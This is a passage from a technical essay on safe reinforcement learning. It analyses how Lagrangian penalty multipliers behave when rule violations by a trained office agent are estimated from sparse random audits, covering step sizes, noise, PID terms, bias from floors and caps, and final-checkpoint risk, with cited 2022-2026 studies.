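The violation predictor only spreads the penalty over steps and episodes, so the multiplier λ depends on random audits alone, and in four updates out of five they find no violations. Predicted costs exist for every episode, but their bias can make them unsuitable for setting λ. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) reports that when the multiplier followed a critic's average prediction, bias in the predictions kept the agent from learning a safe policy, and the usual remedies for that bias did not help. The method worked once the multiplier followed the real cost of each training episode, provided that the step size was low enough.

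How small the multiplier's step size must be depends on how many violations the audits find. *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the safe reinforcement-learning library OmniSafe, says only that a large step size or starting value can leave the agent with little reward, while a small one can let it break the constraint. A simple model of the loop gives numerical estimates.

### A straight-line model of the loop

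Since the multiplier update is integral control, λ contains the sum of all past errors as well as the sum of all past gaps. Write ε_j = p̂_j − p_j for the sampling error at update j. Ignoring the floor at zero, which the next section takes up,

λ_k = λ_0 + η Σ (p_j − d) + η Σ ε_j.

If the policy did not respond to λ, the typical size of the last sum would grow without limit. With 200 audits per update, each error has a standard deviation σ of 0.0022. At a step size of 1,000, the errors from 100 updates would move λ by about 22 points in a typical run, even if the agent stayed exactly at its budget.

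The policy's response stops the drift. When λ is too high by chance, the agent breaks the rule less often, the audits find fewer violations, and λ comes down again. Let λ* be the multiplier at which the agent just meets its budget, and let a be the amount by which one more point of λ lowers the violation rate. Near the budget, a straight line approximates the response:

p ≈ d − a(λ − λ*).

Substituting this into the update gives a rule for the gap g = p − d:

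g_{k+1} = (1 − θ) g_k − θ ε_k, where θ = ηa.

Each update removes a fraction θ of the gap and adds a fraction θ of the latest sampling error. At θ = 1, the update is sized to cancel the whole measured gap. Above 1 it overshoots, and above 2 the overshoots grow with each update.

In the long run, the variance v of the gap must be the same before and after an update, so

v = (1 − θ)² v + θ²σ², which gives v = σ² θ/(2 − θ).

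The violation rate therefore fluctuates around the budget with a standard deviation of

σ √(θ/(2 − θ)), where σ² = p(1 − p)/n.

The sampling variance changes with p, but it is almost exactly proportional to p when violations are rare. Since p averages to the budget d, we can use the variance at p = d to approximate the average variance.

Suppose the office agent meets its budget at λ* = 50, and one more point of λ lowers its violation rate by 2 per cent of the budget, so that a = 0.00002. With η = 1,000, θ is 0.02. The violation rate then fluctuates by about 22 per cent of the budget, and a disturbance takes 50 updates to shrink to 37 per cent of its original size. (A disturbance is anything other than λ that changes the violation rate, such as a new kind of task.)

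### Four violations in the loop's memory

The formula also gives the number of audits needed for a chosen steadiness. Suppose the company wants the standard deviation of the violation rate to be a fraction r of the budget. Setting σ²θ/(2 − θ) equal to r²d², with σ² ≈ d/n, gives

n(2 − θ)/θ = 1/(r²d).

The left-hand side is the effective number of audits the loop averages over. Unrolling the rule for g shows that the current gap is minus a weighted average of past errors, with weights θ, θ(1 − θ), θ(1 − θ)² and so on. This average is as precise as a plain average over (2 − θ)/θ updates. The audits can come from one large batch, with θ = 1, or from many small ones, with a small θ.

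For r = 0.5 and d = 0.001, the loop needs 1/(0.25 × 0.001) = 4,000 audits in its memory. With 200 audits per update, (2 − θ)/θ must be 20, so θ must be about 0.095. A disturbance then takes about ten updates to shrink to 37 per cent of its initial size.

When the violation rate equals the budget, 4,000 audits contain four violations on average. Whatever the budget, the memory has to hold 1/r² expected violations. Even with this fairly modest target, a single violation has a large effect. Each update with no violations lets the violation rate rise by 9.5 per cent of the budget, while each update with one violation lowers it by 38 per cent of the budget.

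The company can reach the same steadiness with fewer audits if it selects them well. In the earlier example, a monitor with 80 per cent recall and the square-root split reduced the estimate's total variance by a factor of about 3.5. About 1,100 audits in memory would then be enough, and a disturbance would fade in about three updates instead of ten. Auditors' errors increase the number of audits needed. With the fallible auditors described earlier, the memory has to hold about 29,000 audits after correction.

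To choose θ, the company has to know a. Measuring a directly requires telling apart violation rates near the budget, which takes thousands of audits. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show how little one can assume about a. In an expanded version of the study, they trained simulated robots at 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, with ten runs each, and plotted the resulting cost. The curves differed between tasks in scale and shape. On one task, they used the smoothed curve to pick a multiplier that should give a cost of 25, but the average cost was 4.75.

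When θ is small, the standard deviation grows only roughly as the square root of θ. If the true slope is twice what the company assumed, θ is 0.19 instead of 0.095 and the standard deviation rises from 50 to 73 per cent of the budget. If the slope is half the assumed value, the standard deviation falls to 35 per cent, but disturbances last twice as long.

Stooke and colleagues propose a rescaling that would make the slope more predictable by removing the effect of the relative sizes of reward and cost. Spoor and colleagues' version multiplies the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length. For the office agent, this ratio is undefined after every clean update, unless a violation predictor supplies a cost gradient.

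### The delay when the violation rate jumps

A steadier loop responds more slowly to real changes. Suppose a new kind of task raises the office agent's violation rate from 0.001 to 0.01. At first, each batch contains 90 more violating episodes than the budget allows. Each update then multiplies this gap by 1 − θ, so the total excess is 90/θ violating episodes. The table assumes 200 audits per update and a straight-line response.

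| Standard deviation, as share of budget | Audits in memory | θ | Updates until the rate is below twice the budget | Excess violating episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.33 | 6 | 270 |
| 50% | 4,000 | 0.095 | 22 | 945 |
| 25% | 16,000 | 0.025 | 88 | about 3,600 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.004 | 550 | about 22,500 |

Halving the fluctuations requires four times as many audits in memory, which makes the delay roughly four times as long. With a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the budget, the agent would run 5.5 million episodes before its violation rate fell below twice the budget. A company that expects new tasks or tools during training should probably accept a standard deviation of half the budget or more, and work further on finding more violations per audit.

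Because the update sums the gaps, they have to add up to Δλ/η on average for λ to rise by Δλ, whatever path the rate takes. A larger step size reduces this total but lets more noise into λ.

### Where the straight line fails

The violation rate need not respond linearly to λ. If each extra point of λ lowers the rate by the same percentage, the penalty has a greater absolute effect when violations are common. With θ = 0.095 at the budget, the rate in the tenfold example falls below twice the budget after 5 updates, compared with 22 under a linear response, and the total excess is about 240 violating episodes instead of 945. The loop is slower when the rate starts below the budget. An agent at a tenth of its budget needs 23 updates to return to half of it, compared with 6 under a linear response.

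The jump could also come from a kind of violation that barely responds to the penalty, for instance because the task is hard to finish without it. Then a is small and λ keeps rising. Roy and colleagues tested an extreme case in which a video-game character had to obey an impossible rule, never touching the ground. They kept this rule for 7.5 million steps, then replaced it with a feasible one. The ordinary multiplier grew without limit, the critic's errors diverged and performance collapsed. Training stayed stable when they converted the multipliers into weights that added up to 1 with the weight on reward.

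When violations are rare, the slope a also depends on what the auditors find. Unless a predictor estimates violations between the auditors' finds, the response to a higher λ comes in bursts, so a is at best an average over many updates.

Even with a good predictor, the policy takes time to respond. Suppose each update takes it a fraction φ of the way to the violation rate that the current λ would eventually produce. The gap then follows

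g_{k+1} = g_k + (1 − φ)(g_k − g_{k−1}) − φθ(g_k + ε_k),

and its long-run variance is

σ²θ / [2 − φθ/(2 − φ)].

When θ is small this is close to σ²θ/2, however slow the policy is, so the rule for the number of audits survives. But the loop can now oscillate, because λ keeps rising while the policy is still responding to earlier increases. It avoids oscillation only if

θ ≤ (1 − √(1 − φ))²/φ,

which is roughly φ/4 for a slow policy. If the policy covers a tenth of the distance per update, θ must be below about 0.026. At θ = 0.095, the rate would overshoot by 14 per cent of the original jump. After a tenfold jump, that would put it below zero, which in practice means that the agent stops breaking the rule altogether under a needlessly heavy penalty.

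This agrees with the theory of Lagrangian methods, which, according to Spoor and colleagues, converge only if the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. For the office agent, a θ below 0.026 would require a memory of more than 15,000 audits, so a slowly changing policy can limit the step size more tightly than sampling noise does.

### Different ways to use the same audits

The company can leave λ unchanged for 20 batches, pool their 4,000 audits and then correct the whole measured gap. This gives the policy time to settle, but it is the slowest option after a jump. The total excess is 20 × 90 = 1,800 violating episodes, nearly twice as many as with small steps after every batch. This total is the same whenever the jump occurs within the 20 batches. If the jump comes late, the pooled estimate includes only part of it, and the rest remains uncorrected for the next 20 batches.

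Intermediate schedules fall between these two. For a standard deviation of half the budget, the total excess equals 20/(2 − θ) batches at the initial gap. This is 10.5 batches at θ = 0.095 and falls to 10 as θ approaches zero, so updating more often than once per batch would reduce the excess very little.

A moving average seems to offer smoother estimates without a smaller step. It replaces p̂ with

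p̃_k = (1 − γ) p̃_{k−1} + γ p̂_k,

whose variance, when the true rate is constant, is σ²γ/(2 − γ), the same form as before. Feeding p̃ into the multiplier does little good, because λ is already a running sum of past estimates. In the straight-line model, a moving average with coefficient γ has exactly the same effect as a policy that covers a fraction γ of the distance per update. With θ = 0.095 and γ = 0.1, the standard deviation falls from 50 to 49 per cent of the budget, and the loop starts to oscillate. The moving average does spread the effect of a single find over several updates, which may be worth having if sudden changes in λ upset training.

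Pooling the last 20 batches and still updating after every batch is riskier. Each audited violation now counts in 20 successive updates, at a twentieth of its weight each time, so its total effect on λ is unchanged. The average audit in the pool, however, is nearly ten updates old. At θ = 0.095, this delay raises the standard deviation to roughly 60 per cent of the budget. For a window of w batches, the swings grow without limit once θ exceeds

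w(1 − cos(π/w)),

which is 0.25 for 20 batches. A company that treated the pool as a fresh sample of 4,000 audits and corrected the whole gap after every batch, with θ = 1, would be far above that limit.

| Method, 200 audits per batch | Standard deviation, as share of budget | Excess violating episodes after a tenfold jump |
|---|---|---|
| Full correction every 20 batches | 50% | 1,800 |
| Small step (θ = 0.095) every batch | 50% | 945 |
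| Same step on a moving average (γ = 0.1) | 49% | more than 945, then an overshoot |
| Same step on a 20-batch pool | about 60% | more than 945, then an overshoot |

Roy and colleagues had the same difficulty. In preliminary experiments, they updated the multipliers very often from a large set of recent steps, many of which came from earlier versions of the policy. The multipliers overshot considerably and did not settle easily. Using only a few fresh steps would have given noisy estimates, and holding the policy fixed while collecting a large fresh sample would have wasted data.

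As a compromise, they gave the multiplier its own batch size and schedule. In the smaller of their two game worlds, they updated the policy every 200 steps but the multipliers only every 2,000, using the latest 2,000 steps. At the limit of 1 per cent for forbidden terrain, such a batch contains about 20 violating steps. In the larger world, the limit was 0.1 per cent and the batch was 5,000 steps, or about 5 violating steps. They updated the multipliers at every step there, so successive batches overlapped almost completely, but the multipliers' learning rate was 600 times lower. The agent still learned to respect its constraints, which suggests that a pooled window can work if each update is small enough. The learning rates are not directly comparable to η, because their optimiser also rescales each update according to the size of recent gradients.

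These batches also contained far more violations than the office agent's audits do. Roy and colleagues had 5 to 20 violating steps per multiplier batch, while the office agent has an average of 0.2 violating episodes, although neighbouring steps in a game are far from independent.

### Audits of older policies

Pooling also biases the estimate when the violation rate changes. If the office agent's rate has fallen steadily from 0.003 to 0.001 over the last 20 batches, the pooled estimate averages 0.002. The agent now meets its budget of 0.001, but λ keeps rising as if the rate were twice that. If the rate jumps instead, the pooled estimate is too low, and the agent looks safer than it is.

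Reweighting can remove this bias. The company multiplies each old violation by the trajectory weight from the section on audit selection, with the older policy in place of the altered one. To do this, the company has to store each action's probability when the action is taken, because that probability can't be recovered later from an ordinary log.

The weights become more uneven as audits age. Suppose episodes have 50 steps, and each policy update changes the logarithm of a step's probability by an independent amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. After j updates, the logarithm of an episode's weight has a variance of 50 × 0.0025 × j = 0.125j, so a batch of that age is worth about e^(−0.125j) of a fresh one. Together, 20 batches are equivalent to 7.8 fresh batches, or about 1,560 audits instead of 4,000. Even an unlimited window would be worth only 8.5 fresh batches. If policy updates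 are this large, reusing old audits cannot provide the equivalent of 4,000 fresh ones, and the company has to rely on smaller multiplier steps, smaller policy changes or more audits per batch.

Reweighting also cannot reveal a new kind of violation that the older policies hardly ever committed, as with the misdirected emails in the earlier example.

### Waiting for a set number of violations

The company could also time its updates by the earlier option of reading until the auditors have found a set number of violations, h. If that takes T audits of an unchanged policy, the raw ratio h/T is too high on average, because the count always stops on a find. The corrected estimate is

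p̂ = (h − 1)/(T − 1),

and for rare violations its relative standard error is about 1/√(h − 2). A relative error of 50 per cent therefore takes six violations, not four.

The advantage is that the wait is shorter when violations are more frequent. When the violation rate equals the budget, six violations take 6,000 audits, or 30 batches. At ten times the budget, they take 600 audits, or 3 batches. The disadvantage is that the penalty takes longest to decrease when it is too heavy. At a tenth of the budget, the auditors would need 300 batches to find six violations, and λ would stay too high throughout.

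A time limit avoids the long wait but biases the corrected estimate. Moving λ by a multiple of the sum of V − d over all audits since the last change is safer. If the decision to stop depends only on audits already read, the expected value of this sum is (p − d) times the expected number of audits, whichever event triggers the update. The trigger then only postpones the ordinary update, so it does not reduce the number of violations needed for a steady loop.

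### Proportional and derivative terms

Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the running sum to dampen oscillation and react earlier. Their proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, in the form that Spoor and colleagues give, sets

λ = max(0, K_P × gap + K_I × sum of gaps + K_D × latest increase in cost).

The proportional term responds to the current gap and disappears when the gap closes. The derivative term responds when the cost is rising, even if still below the limit. In Safety Gym, the method achieved the best results published at the time.

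With rare audits, the derivative term amplifies noise because it subtracts one estimate from another. The two sampling errors are independent, so the variance of the difference is 2σ². With 200 audits per batch, the standard deviation of the difference is 3.2 times the budget. If the violation rate doubles from 0.001 to 0.002, the difference grows by 0.001, but a single violation found by chance after an update with none adds 0.005.

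The formula also sets decreases to zero, so the errors do not cancel. If the office agent stays exactly at its budget, the measured increase still averages 0.83 times the budget per update. The integral term can compensate for this average, but not for the individual spikes. The company should either set K_D to zero or compute the derivative over many batches, which would make it too slow to give an early warning.

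The proportional term also needs caution. Suppose K_P is large enough for this term alone to offset half of the measured gap, while the integral part keeps θ = 0.095. In the straight-line model with an immediate response, the standard deviation of the violation rate rises from 0.5 to 1.5 times the budget, because every violation that an audit happens to find causes a large temporary cut in the rate. A proportional term is more useful when the policy responds slowly, because it can dampen the oscillation that the delay causes, but the gain still has to be small.

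Spoor and colleagues compared the plain update with a controller that had proportional and integral terms but no derivative term. The first version of their paper covered four navigation tasks for a simulated robot. On the Circle task, 44.7 per cent of steps were in violation with the plain update and 17.3 per cent with the controller. On the Goal task, the controller never reached the cost limit. They conclude that such controllers shift the problem of stability to the choice of gains instead of solving it. In the expanded version, which covered eight tasks with two cost limits each, no method was best throughout.

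The controller's better result on Circle may come more from its smaller steps than from its proportional term. Spoor and colleagues list a step size of 0.035 for the plain update and an integral gain of 0.0001 for the controller, which is 350 times smaller. The much smaller gain would also help explain why the controller failed to reach the limit on Goal. They acknowledge that they tested only one set of gains, so the study cannot separate the effect of the smaller steps from that of the proportional term.

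Although the plain update oscillated during training, it ended with about the same reward and cost as the best fixed multiplier on Circle and Goal, and it did better on the other two navigation tasks. However, each update used 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. At the cost limit of 25 per episode, that is about 500 units of cost, compared with 0.2 violations for the office agent's multiplier.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an observer, which estimates disturbances from the measured cost so that the multiplier can compensate for them. It treats the plain update and PID control as special cases, and reports less oscillation in simulated environments. With only 200 audits, a disturbance would be hard to distinguish from sampling error, because a single violation found raises the estimated rate to five times the budget.

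### Separating the stored multiplier from the one in use

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making*, address the build-up of sampling noise directly. Their method keeps two values, a stored multiplier u and a working multiplier that the policy trains against:

λ = max(0, u + ρ(p̂ − d)).

After each update, u moves a fraction β of the way towards λ. While λ is positive, u changes by βρ(p̂ − d), which is ordinary integral control with a step size of βρ. The policy also receives a proportional correction of ρ(p̂ − d). If the estimate is far enough below the budget for λ to reach zero, u shrinks by the fraction β. An older method replaces u with λ, which corresponds to β = 1.

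The paper proves that the method converges when the objective is strongly convex, the constraints are linear and the measurements are exact. With noisy batches of fixed size B, the average squared error stops falling at a floor of order 1/√B. Shrinking the steps does not remove this floor, because each noisy estimate also enters the working multiplier directly through ρ. Halving the floor requires four times as many samples per batch. If λ stays well away from zero, the floor is of order 1/B, so doubling the batch size is enough to halve it. The straight-line model, which ignores the boundary at zero, also gives a squared error proportional to 1/n.

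Liu and colleagues tested the updates on optimisation problems with known solutions. The table shows the average violation late in training, the share of late steps within the tolerance of 0.05, and how much the multiplier moved.

| Problem | Update | Violation | Within tolerance | Multiplier movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Plain | 0.599 | 0% | 0.0023 |
| Linear | Full replacement (β = 1) | 0.037 | 64% | 0.691 |
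| Linear | Partial (β < 1) | 0.043 | 61% | 0.0035 |
| Quadratic | Plain | 0.484 | 0% | 0.0013 |
| Quadratic | Full replacement (β = 1) | 0.023 | 83% | 0.186 |
| Quadratic | Partial (β < 1) | 0.015 | 98% | 0.0017 |
| Non-convex | Plain | 0.245 | 0% | 0.0005 |
| Non-convex | Full replacement (β = 1) | 0.0014 | 100% | 0.104 |
| Non-convex | Partial (β < 1) | 0.0023 | 100% | 0.0006 |

The partial update kept violations about as low as full replacement did, while moving the multiplier 100 to 200 times less. The paper also claims that it fluctuates less than standard methods in general, but the plain update moved the multiplier even less on all three problems. The plain update may have been too slow to reach an effective level in the time it had. In a separate test on fair ranking, its multiplier ended at 1.4, while those of the partial and full updates ended between 15 and 32. A plain update with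 a larger step size would have been a useful comparison.

The partial update also did better in more practical tasks. In a simulated problem of setting prices and stock levels, the plain update met the shortage limit reliably in 23 of 25 runs under normal conditions and in none under stress. The partial update did so in all 25 runs under both conditions, though it earned about 2 per cent less profit under stress. In a task of planning electricity reserves from batches of 256 samples, the partial update stayed within tolerance 73 per cent of the time, while the plain update never did, and their costs were almost the same.

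None of these tasks involved reinforcement learning or violations as rare as the office agent's. A large ρ would also cause the same problem with chance finds as the proportional term. Liu and colleagues' tests of a moving average are closer to the audited setting because they used sparse batches with extra noise. Adding the average to the partial update made the multiplier move less but respond too late, and the share of steps within tolerance fell from 100 to 54 per cent on the linear problem and from 100 to 74 per cent on the quadratic one.

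## How estimation error becomes excess caution or excess violation

Overestimates and underestimates of the violation rate cancel over time in an ordinary running sum, so noise alone does not make an agent too cautious or too careless. If the training code puts a floor, a cap or a decay on the noisy estimate, it affects one kind of error more than the other, and the penalty drifts in one direction.

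### What the running sum guarantees

The floor at zero can only raise λ, so after every update

λ_{k+1} ≥ λ_k + η(p̂_k − d).

Moving terms gives p̂_k − d ≤ (λ_{k+1} − λ_k)/η. When these inequalities are added over K updates, the intermediate multipliers cancel, leaving

average of p̂ ≤ d + (λ_K − λ_0)/(ηK).

Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026) apply this argument to mobile-phone base stations with energy budgets in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*. They start from a multiplier of zero, make the step size proportional to 1/√K, and prove that the average excess shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K. Their theorem replaces the sampled costs with expected values, so it leaves out sampling noise, but the inequality above holds for any sequence of estimates, however noisy. If the auditors draw a fresh random sample from every batch, p̂ equals the true rate on average, so the same bound holds for the expected true rate,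 with the expected λ_K in place of λ_K.

For the office agent, suppose λ has to rise from 0 to 50 with η = 1,000. The extra term is then 0.05/K, which equals the budget over 50 updates and a tenth of the budget over 500. In both cases, the total excess is about 500 violating episodes.

Noise in the estimate therefore need not move the average violation rate away from the budget. A steady bias does, because the loop holds the estimated rate at the budget regardless of the true rate.

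### The sawtooth and the last policy

An average over many updates can hide large swings. The table shows the office agent over 20 updates in which the auditors find four violations. It assumes the straight-line response from the previous section, with the agent exactly at its budget when λ = 50. The larger step size, 4,750, is the one that gave a standard deviation of half the budget.

| Audit results | λ at η = 1,000 | True rate per 1,000 | λ at η = 4,750 | True rate per 1,000 |
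|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 1.00 | 50 | 1.00 |
| 10 clean updates | 40 | 1.20 | 2.5 | 1.95 |
| 1 update with one violation | 44 | 1.12 | 21.5 | 1.57 |
| 2 clean updates | 42 | 1.16 | 12 | 1.76 |
| 1 update with two violations | 51 | 0.98 | 54.8 | 0.91 |
| 1 update with one violation | 55 | 0.90 | 73.8 | 0.53 |
| 5 clean updates | 50 | 1.00 | 50 | 1.00 |

The auditors found 4 violations in 4,000 audits, so the estimated rate averaged exactly 1 per 1,000 and λ ended where it began. The true rate averaged 1.06 per 1,000 with the smaller step and 1.29 per 1,000 with the larger one, because the auditors found slightly fewer violations than those policies produce on average.

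The penalty decreases in many small steps while audits are clean, then jumps when one finds a violation. The violation rate rises slowly while audits are clean and drops suddenly after a violation is found, so it is above the budget a little more than half the time. If training stops at an arbitrary update, the last policy can come from any point in this cycle. With the larger step, there is roughly a one in six chance that its violation rate is more than 1.5 times the budget.

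The theory has the same gap between the average and the last policy. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual guarantees apply to a mixture policy. To use one, the company would have to store every policy from training and draw one at random each time it ran the agent. The constraint then holds on average over the draw, but a single policy in the mixture may break it badly. In practice, people deploy the final policy and give up the guarantee, according to *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

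One remedy is to average the multipliers instead of the policies. In one version of the algorithm in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, Lu and colleagues run all the updates, average the multipliers, and train a new policy from the original starting point with the penalty fixed at that average. They also add a bonus for random behaviour so that each multiplier has only one best policy. For the office agent with the larger step, averaging λ over 100 updates would reduce the standard deviation of the final rate from 50 to about 21 per cent of the budget, but it would require another training run. Their proof assumes that the algorithm can compute each policy's constraint value exactly, whereas 200 audits give only an estimate.

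### How a floor turns noise into caution

Suppose the correct penalty is zero and the measured signal is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average signal is zero. But if the code replaces negative values with zero, the signal becomes +1 or 0, and its average is one half.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium bias and convergence in augmented primal–dual dynamics with sampled constraints*, analyse this effect in methods that keep a stored multiplier u and train the policy against a working multiplier,

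λ = max(0, u + ρ(p̂ − d)).

The previous section described a method of this type. Let s = u + ρ(p − d) be the value inside the brackets when the rate is known exactly, and let ε be the sampling error after multiplication by ρ. Since max(0, t) = (t + |t|)/2 and ε averages zero, the bias in the working multiplier is

E[max(0, s + ε)] − max(0, s) = (E|s + ε| − |s|)/2.

This is never negative. It is zero only if the noise can never carry the sum across zero. For normal errors with standard deviation τ,

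bias = τφ(|s|/τ) − |s|Φ(−|s|/τ),

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The bias is largest at s = 0, where it equals τ/√(2π), or about 0.4τ. Averaging four times as many observations halves it.

Liu, Chen and colleagues use a small example to show that a policy's response need not eventually correct a biased penalty, so the bias may do harm. They choose a number x to minimise x²/2 − hx, subject to x ≤ 0. Without the constraint the best choice would be x = h, so the correct solution is x = 0 with a multiplier of h. They set ρ = 1, and each measurement of x is wrong by +τ or −τ with equal probability, where τ is larger than h.

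Near the solution, a negative error makes the working multiplier zero, so its average is (u + x + τ)/2. The stored multiplier stops moving when it equals this average, which means u = x + τ. The choice of x stops moving when h − x = u. Solving the two equations gives

x̄ = (h − τ)/2 and ū = (h + τ)/2.

Here x̄ is below zero, so part of the allowance is unused, but the multiplier is still higher than the correct value h. In a correct solution, the penalty is zero unless the whole allowance is used. The wrong solution is also stable, so training returns to it after a small disturbance. For h = 1 and τ = 2, the formula predicts x = −0.5. In 32 simulated runs of 20,000 updates, the final value averaged −0.497.

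### Fixed scales and shrinking steps

Shrinking the training steps does not remove this bias, because ρ stays fixed and the noise inside the maximum does not shrink. The ordinary update, max(0, λ + η(p̂ − d)), multiplies the noise by the step size η, so a smaller step also reduces the noise inside the maximum.

Suppose the office agent would stay at half its budget without any penalty, so the correct λ is zero. If a small penalty does not change the agent's behaviour, the ordinary update keeps λ at 2.2 points on average when η = 1,000, and at 0.22 points when η = 100. With a fixed ρ, smaller steps do not produce this reduction.

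For audits, the bias is easiest to compute when λ = 0 and the agent is exactly at its budget, p = d. The error p̂ − d then averages zero, so its positive and negative parts have the same average size. With 200 audits, the error is negative only when the auditors find no violation. It then equals −d, and the probability of that is (1 − d)ⁿ. Hence

bias = ρd(1 − d)ⁿ ≈ 0.82ρd.

With ρ = 1,000, this is a penalty of 0.82 points per violation when the correct penalty is zero. An agent at half its budget would still face 0.40ρd. Even if the auditors read all 10,000 logs, an agent at its budget would face a bias of about 0.125ρd, because the number of violations varies from batch to batch.

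The bias disappears when the stored multiplier is large. A count of violations cannot be negative, so p̂ can fall at most d below the budget, and a clean batch subtracts at most ρd. If u is 50, the floor has no effect until ρ exceeds 50,000. For ρ = 20,000, the normal formula wrongly gives a bias of about 3 points, when the actual bias is zero. Correcting for auditors' mistakes weakens this protection, because the corrected estimate can be negative. With the fallible auditors described earlier, the floor starts to matter when ρ exceeds about 7,600. The bias therefore matters mainly when following the rule reduces the agent's reward only slightly, so that the correct penalty is near zero, or when the company's estimates can go far below zero.

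Some training code creates a much larger bias by counting only excesses, max(0, p̂ − d). In their work on residual-controlled multipliers, Liu and colleagues point out that this signal keeps noise from constraints the agent already meets out of the multiplier, but cannot lower it. For an office agent at its budget, λ would rise by an average of 0.82 points per update at η = 1,000. λ would keep rising until the agent stopped breaking the rule altogether.

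### Averaging before the floor

To repair the bias, Liu, Chen and colleagues estimate the constraint recursively before they apply the maximum. In the audited setting, each new batch would update a running estimate y, which then sets the penalty:

y ← (1 − γ)y + γp̂ and λ = max(0, u + ρ(y − d)).

This moving average did little for the ordinary update in the previous section, but here it averages the estimates before the maximum cuts off the low ones, so high and low estimates can cancel. Both γ and the training step shrink over time, the training step faster, so that y can track the changing policy. Liu, Chen and colleagues prove that the method converges to a correct solution for smooth convex problems without more samples per update, but training a neural-network policy is not a convex problem. A constant γ of 0.1 would reduce the office agent's bias from 0.82ρd to about 0.2ρd but would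 delay the penalty's response.

They also compared methods on artificial problems with 20 or 50 variables and four constraints. The table shows results averaged over 48 runs of 20,000 observations each, at the higher noise level.

| Method | Error in the objective | Constraint violation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling, one observation per update | 0.369 | 0 |
| Direct sampling, four observations per update | 0.096 | 0 |
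| Recursive estimate | 0.0053 | 0.0084 |
| Ordinary update with shrinking steps | 0.0055 | 0.0104 |

Direct sampling's error in the objective was about 70 times that of the recursive estimate, but anyone who checked only the constraint would still choose it. The ordinary update did nearly as well as the repaired method, and at the lower noise level its objective error was slightly smaller. A company that already uses the ordinary update with small steps therefore has little reason to change.

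The choice is harder if the company needs the final policy to be reliable. Lu and colleagues' method in *Augmented Lagrangian Method* has a guarantee for the final policy, but it also passes the constraint value through a positive part, with a fixed penalty scale. Their analysis uses exact constraint values. With sparse audits, the method would be vulnerable to the same bias, so averaging the audit results before that step would be sensible.

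### Caps, decay and flattering checkpoints

A cap on the multiplier discards increases, whereas the floor discards decreases, so the summed inequality no longer holds. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) keeps λ between zero and a maximum while updating it from estimated costs, and bounds the average violation by comparing the updates with a multiplier fixed at that maximum. If the maximum is below the penalty the agent needs, the violation rate stays above the budget. For example, if the office agent needs λ = 50 and the cap is 30, its violation rate will be at least 1.4 times the budget. The average will be higher than that because noise can push λ below the cap but not above it.

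The necessary penalty can be large when the budget is small. Jeong and colleagues prove that, without sampling noise, the excess can push the multiplier up only while it is below

(reward advantage over the safest policy + optimisation error)/ζ.

The Slater gap ζ is how far below the budget d the safest available policy can bring the violation rate. A rate cannot be negative, so ζ is at most d. Suppose the office agent's safest policy never breaks the rule, so that ζ = d = 0.001, and earns 0.1 points per episode less than an agent with no penalty. Ignoring optimisation error, the limit is 0.1/0.001 = 100. With a budget of 1 in 10,000 and the same loss of reward, it would be 1,000. A cap that worked on a benchmark with a larger violation budget may therefore be far too low for a rare violation.

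Reducing the multiplier by a fixed percentage whenever a batch shows no violation can also cause excess violation. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) uses such a rule for one of its two multipliers, and adds an amount proportional to the size of the violation when one occurs. When a simulator reports every violation, a batch without any is good evidence of safe behaviour. But the office agent's audits show no violation in 82 per cent of updates even when the agent is exactly at its budget.

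Suppose each violation found adds 4 points to λ and each clean update removes a fixed share of it. The increases and decreases balance at a violation rate of about 0.7 times the budget if the share is 1 per cent, and about 1.4 times the budget if it is 5 per cent. The rule doesn't use the budget, so the company would match it only by choosing the right share.

Another version of Lu and colleagues' algorithm deliberately decays the multiplier slightly at every update, to stop the last policy from oscillating. But a multiplier that loses 1 per cent per update stays level only if the violation rate remains above the budget. In the straight-line model with η = 1,000, λ would settle at about 33 instead of 50, and the violation rate at 1.33 times the budget. Weaker decay reduces this excess but also dampens the oscillation less.

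Excess violation can also come from causes described earlier. The multiplier may adjust slowly when the violation rate jumps, auditors may miss violations, or the multiplier may be based on a predictor that underestimates violations.

Choosing which policy to keep can add more error. Suppose the company keeps the checkpoint with the highest reward among those with a long clean record. In the sawtooth table, this is probably the policy after ten clean updates, because it has the lowest penalty and so gives up the least reward. With the larger step, its violation rate is 1.95 times the budget, yet 200 fresh audits of it would still find no violations about two times in three.

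### Final policies far from their budget

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning When to Act* how far a final policy can end up from its budget. They trained controllers to balance a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a simulated drone, using DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each available action. As a baseline for their own method, they added a capped multiplier with a budget of 0.01. A cost occurred at every step where a short forecast put the machine beyond a safety threshold. The table gives the average share of such steps across three training runs, each tested on 100 episodes. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest reward per step.

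| Task | Budget | Final policy | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1% | 42% | 6.2% |
| Pole on a cart | 1% | 19% | 0.5% |
| Drone | 1% | 66% | 35% |

All three final policies were far over budget on average, and only one of the best checkpoints met the budget. The pendulum runs also varied greatly, with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. The simulator computed the cost at every step, so sparse audits did not cause these failures. A company relying on audits would have the same problem and much less information about it.

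Some of the deterioration probably came from the learning algorithm, DQN, rather than from the multiplier. Haroon and colleagues' method, which overrides dangerous actions instead of using a multiplier, also got worse by the end of training. It overrode the action on about 12 per cent of steps in the final cart and drone policies, compared with 0.04 and 2 per cent at the best checkpoints. On a more complex drone, a multiplier combined with a different algorithm, SAC, produced no steps beyond the safety threshold.

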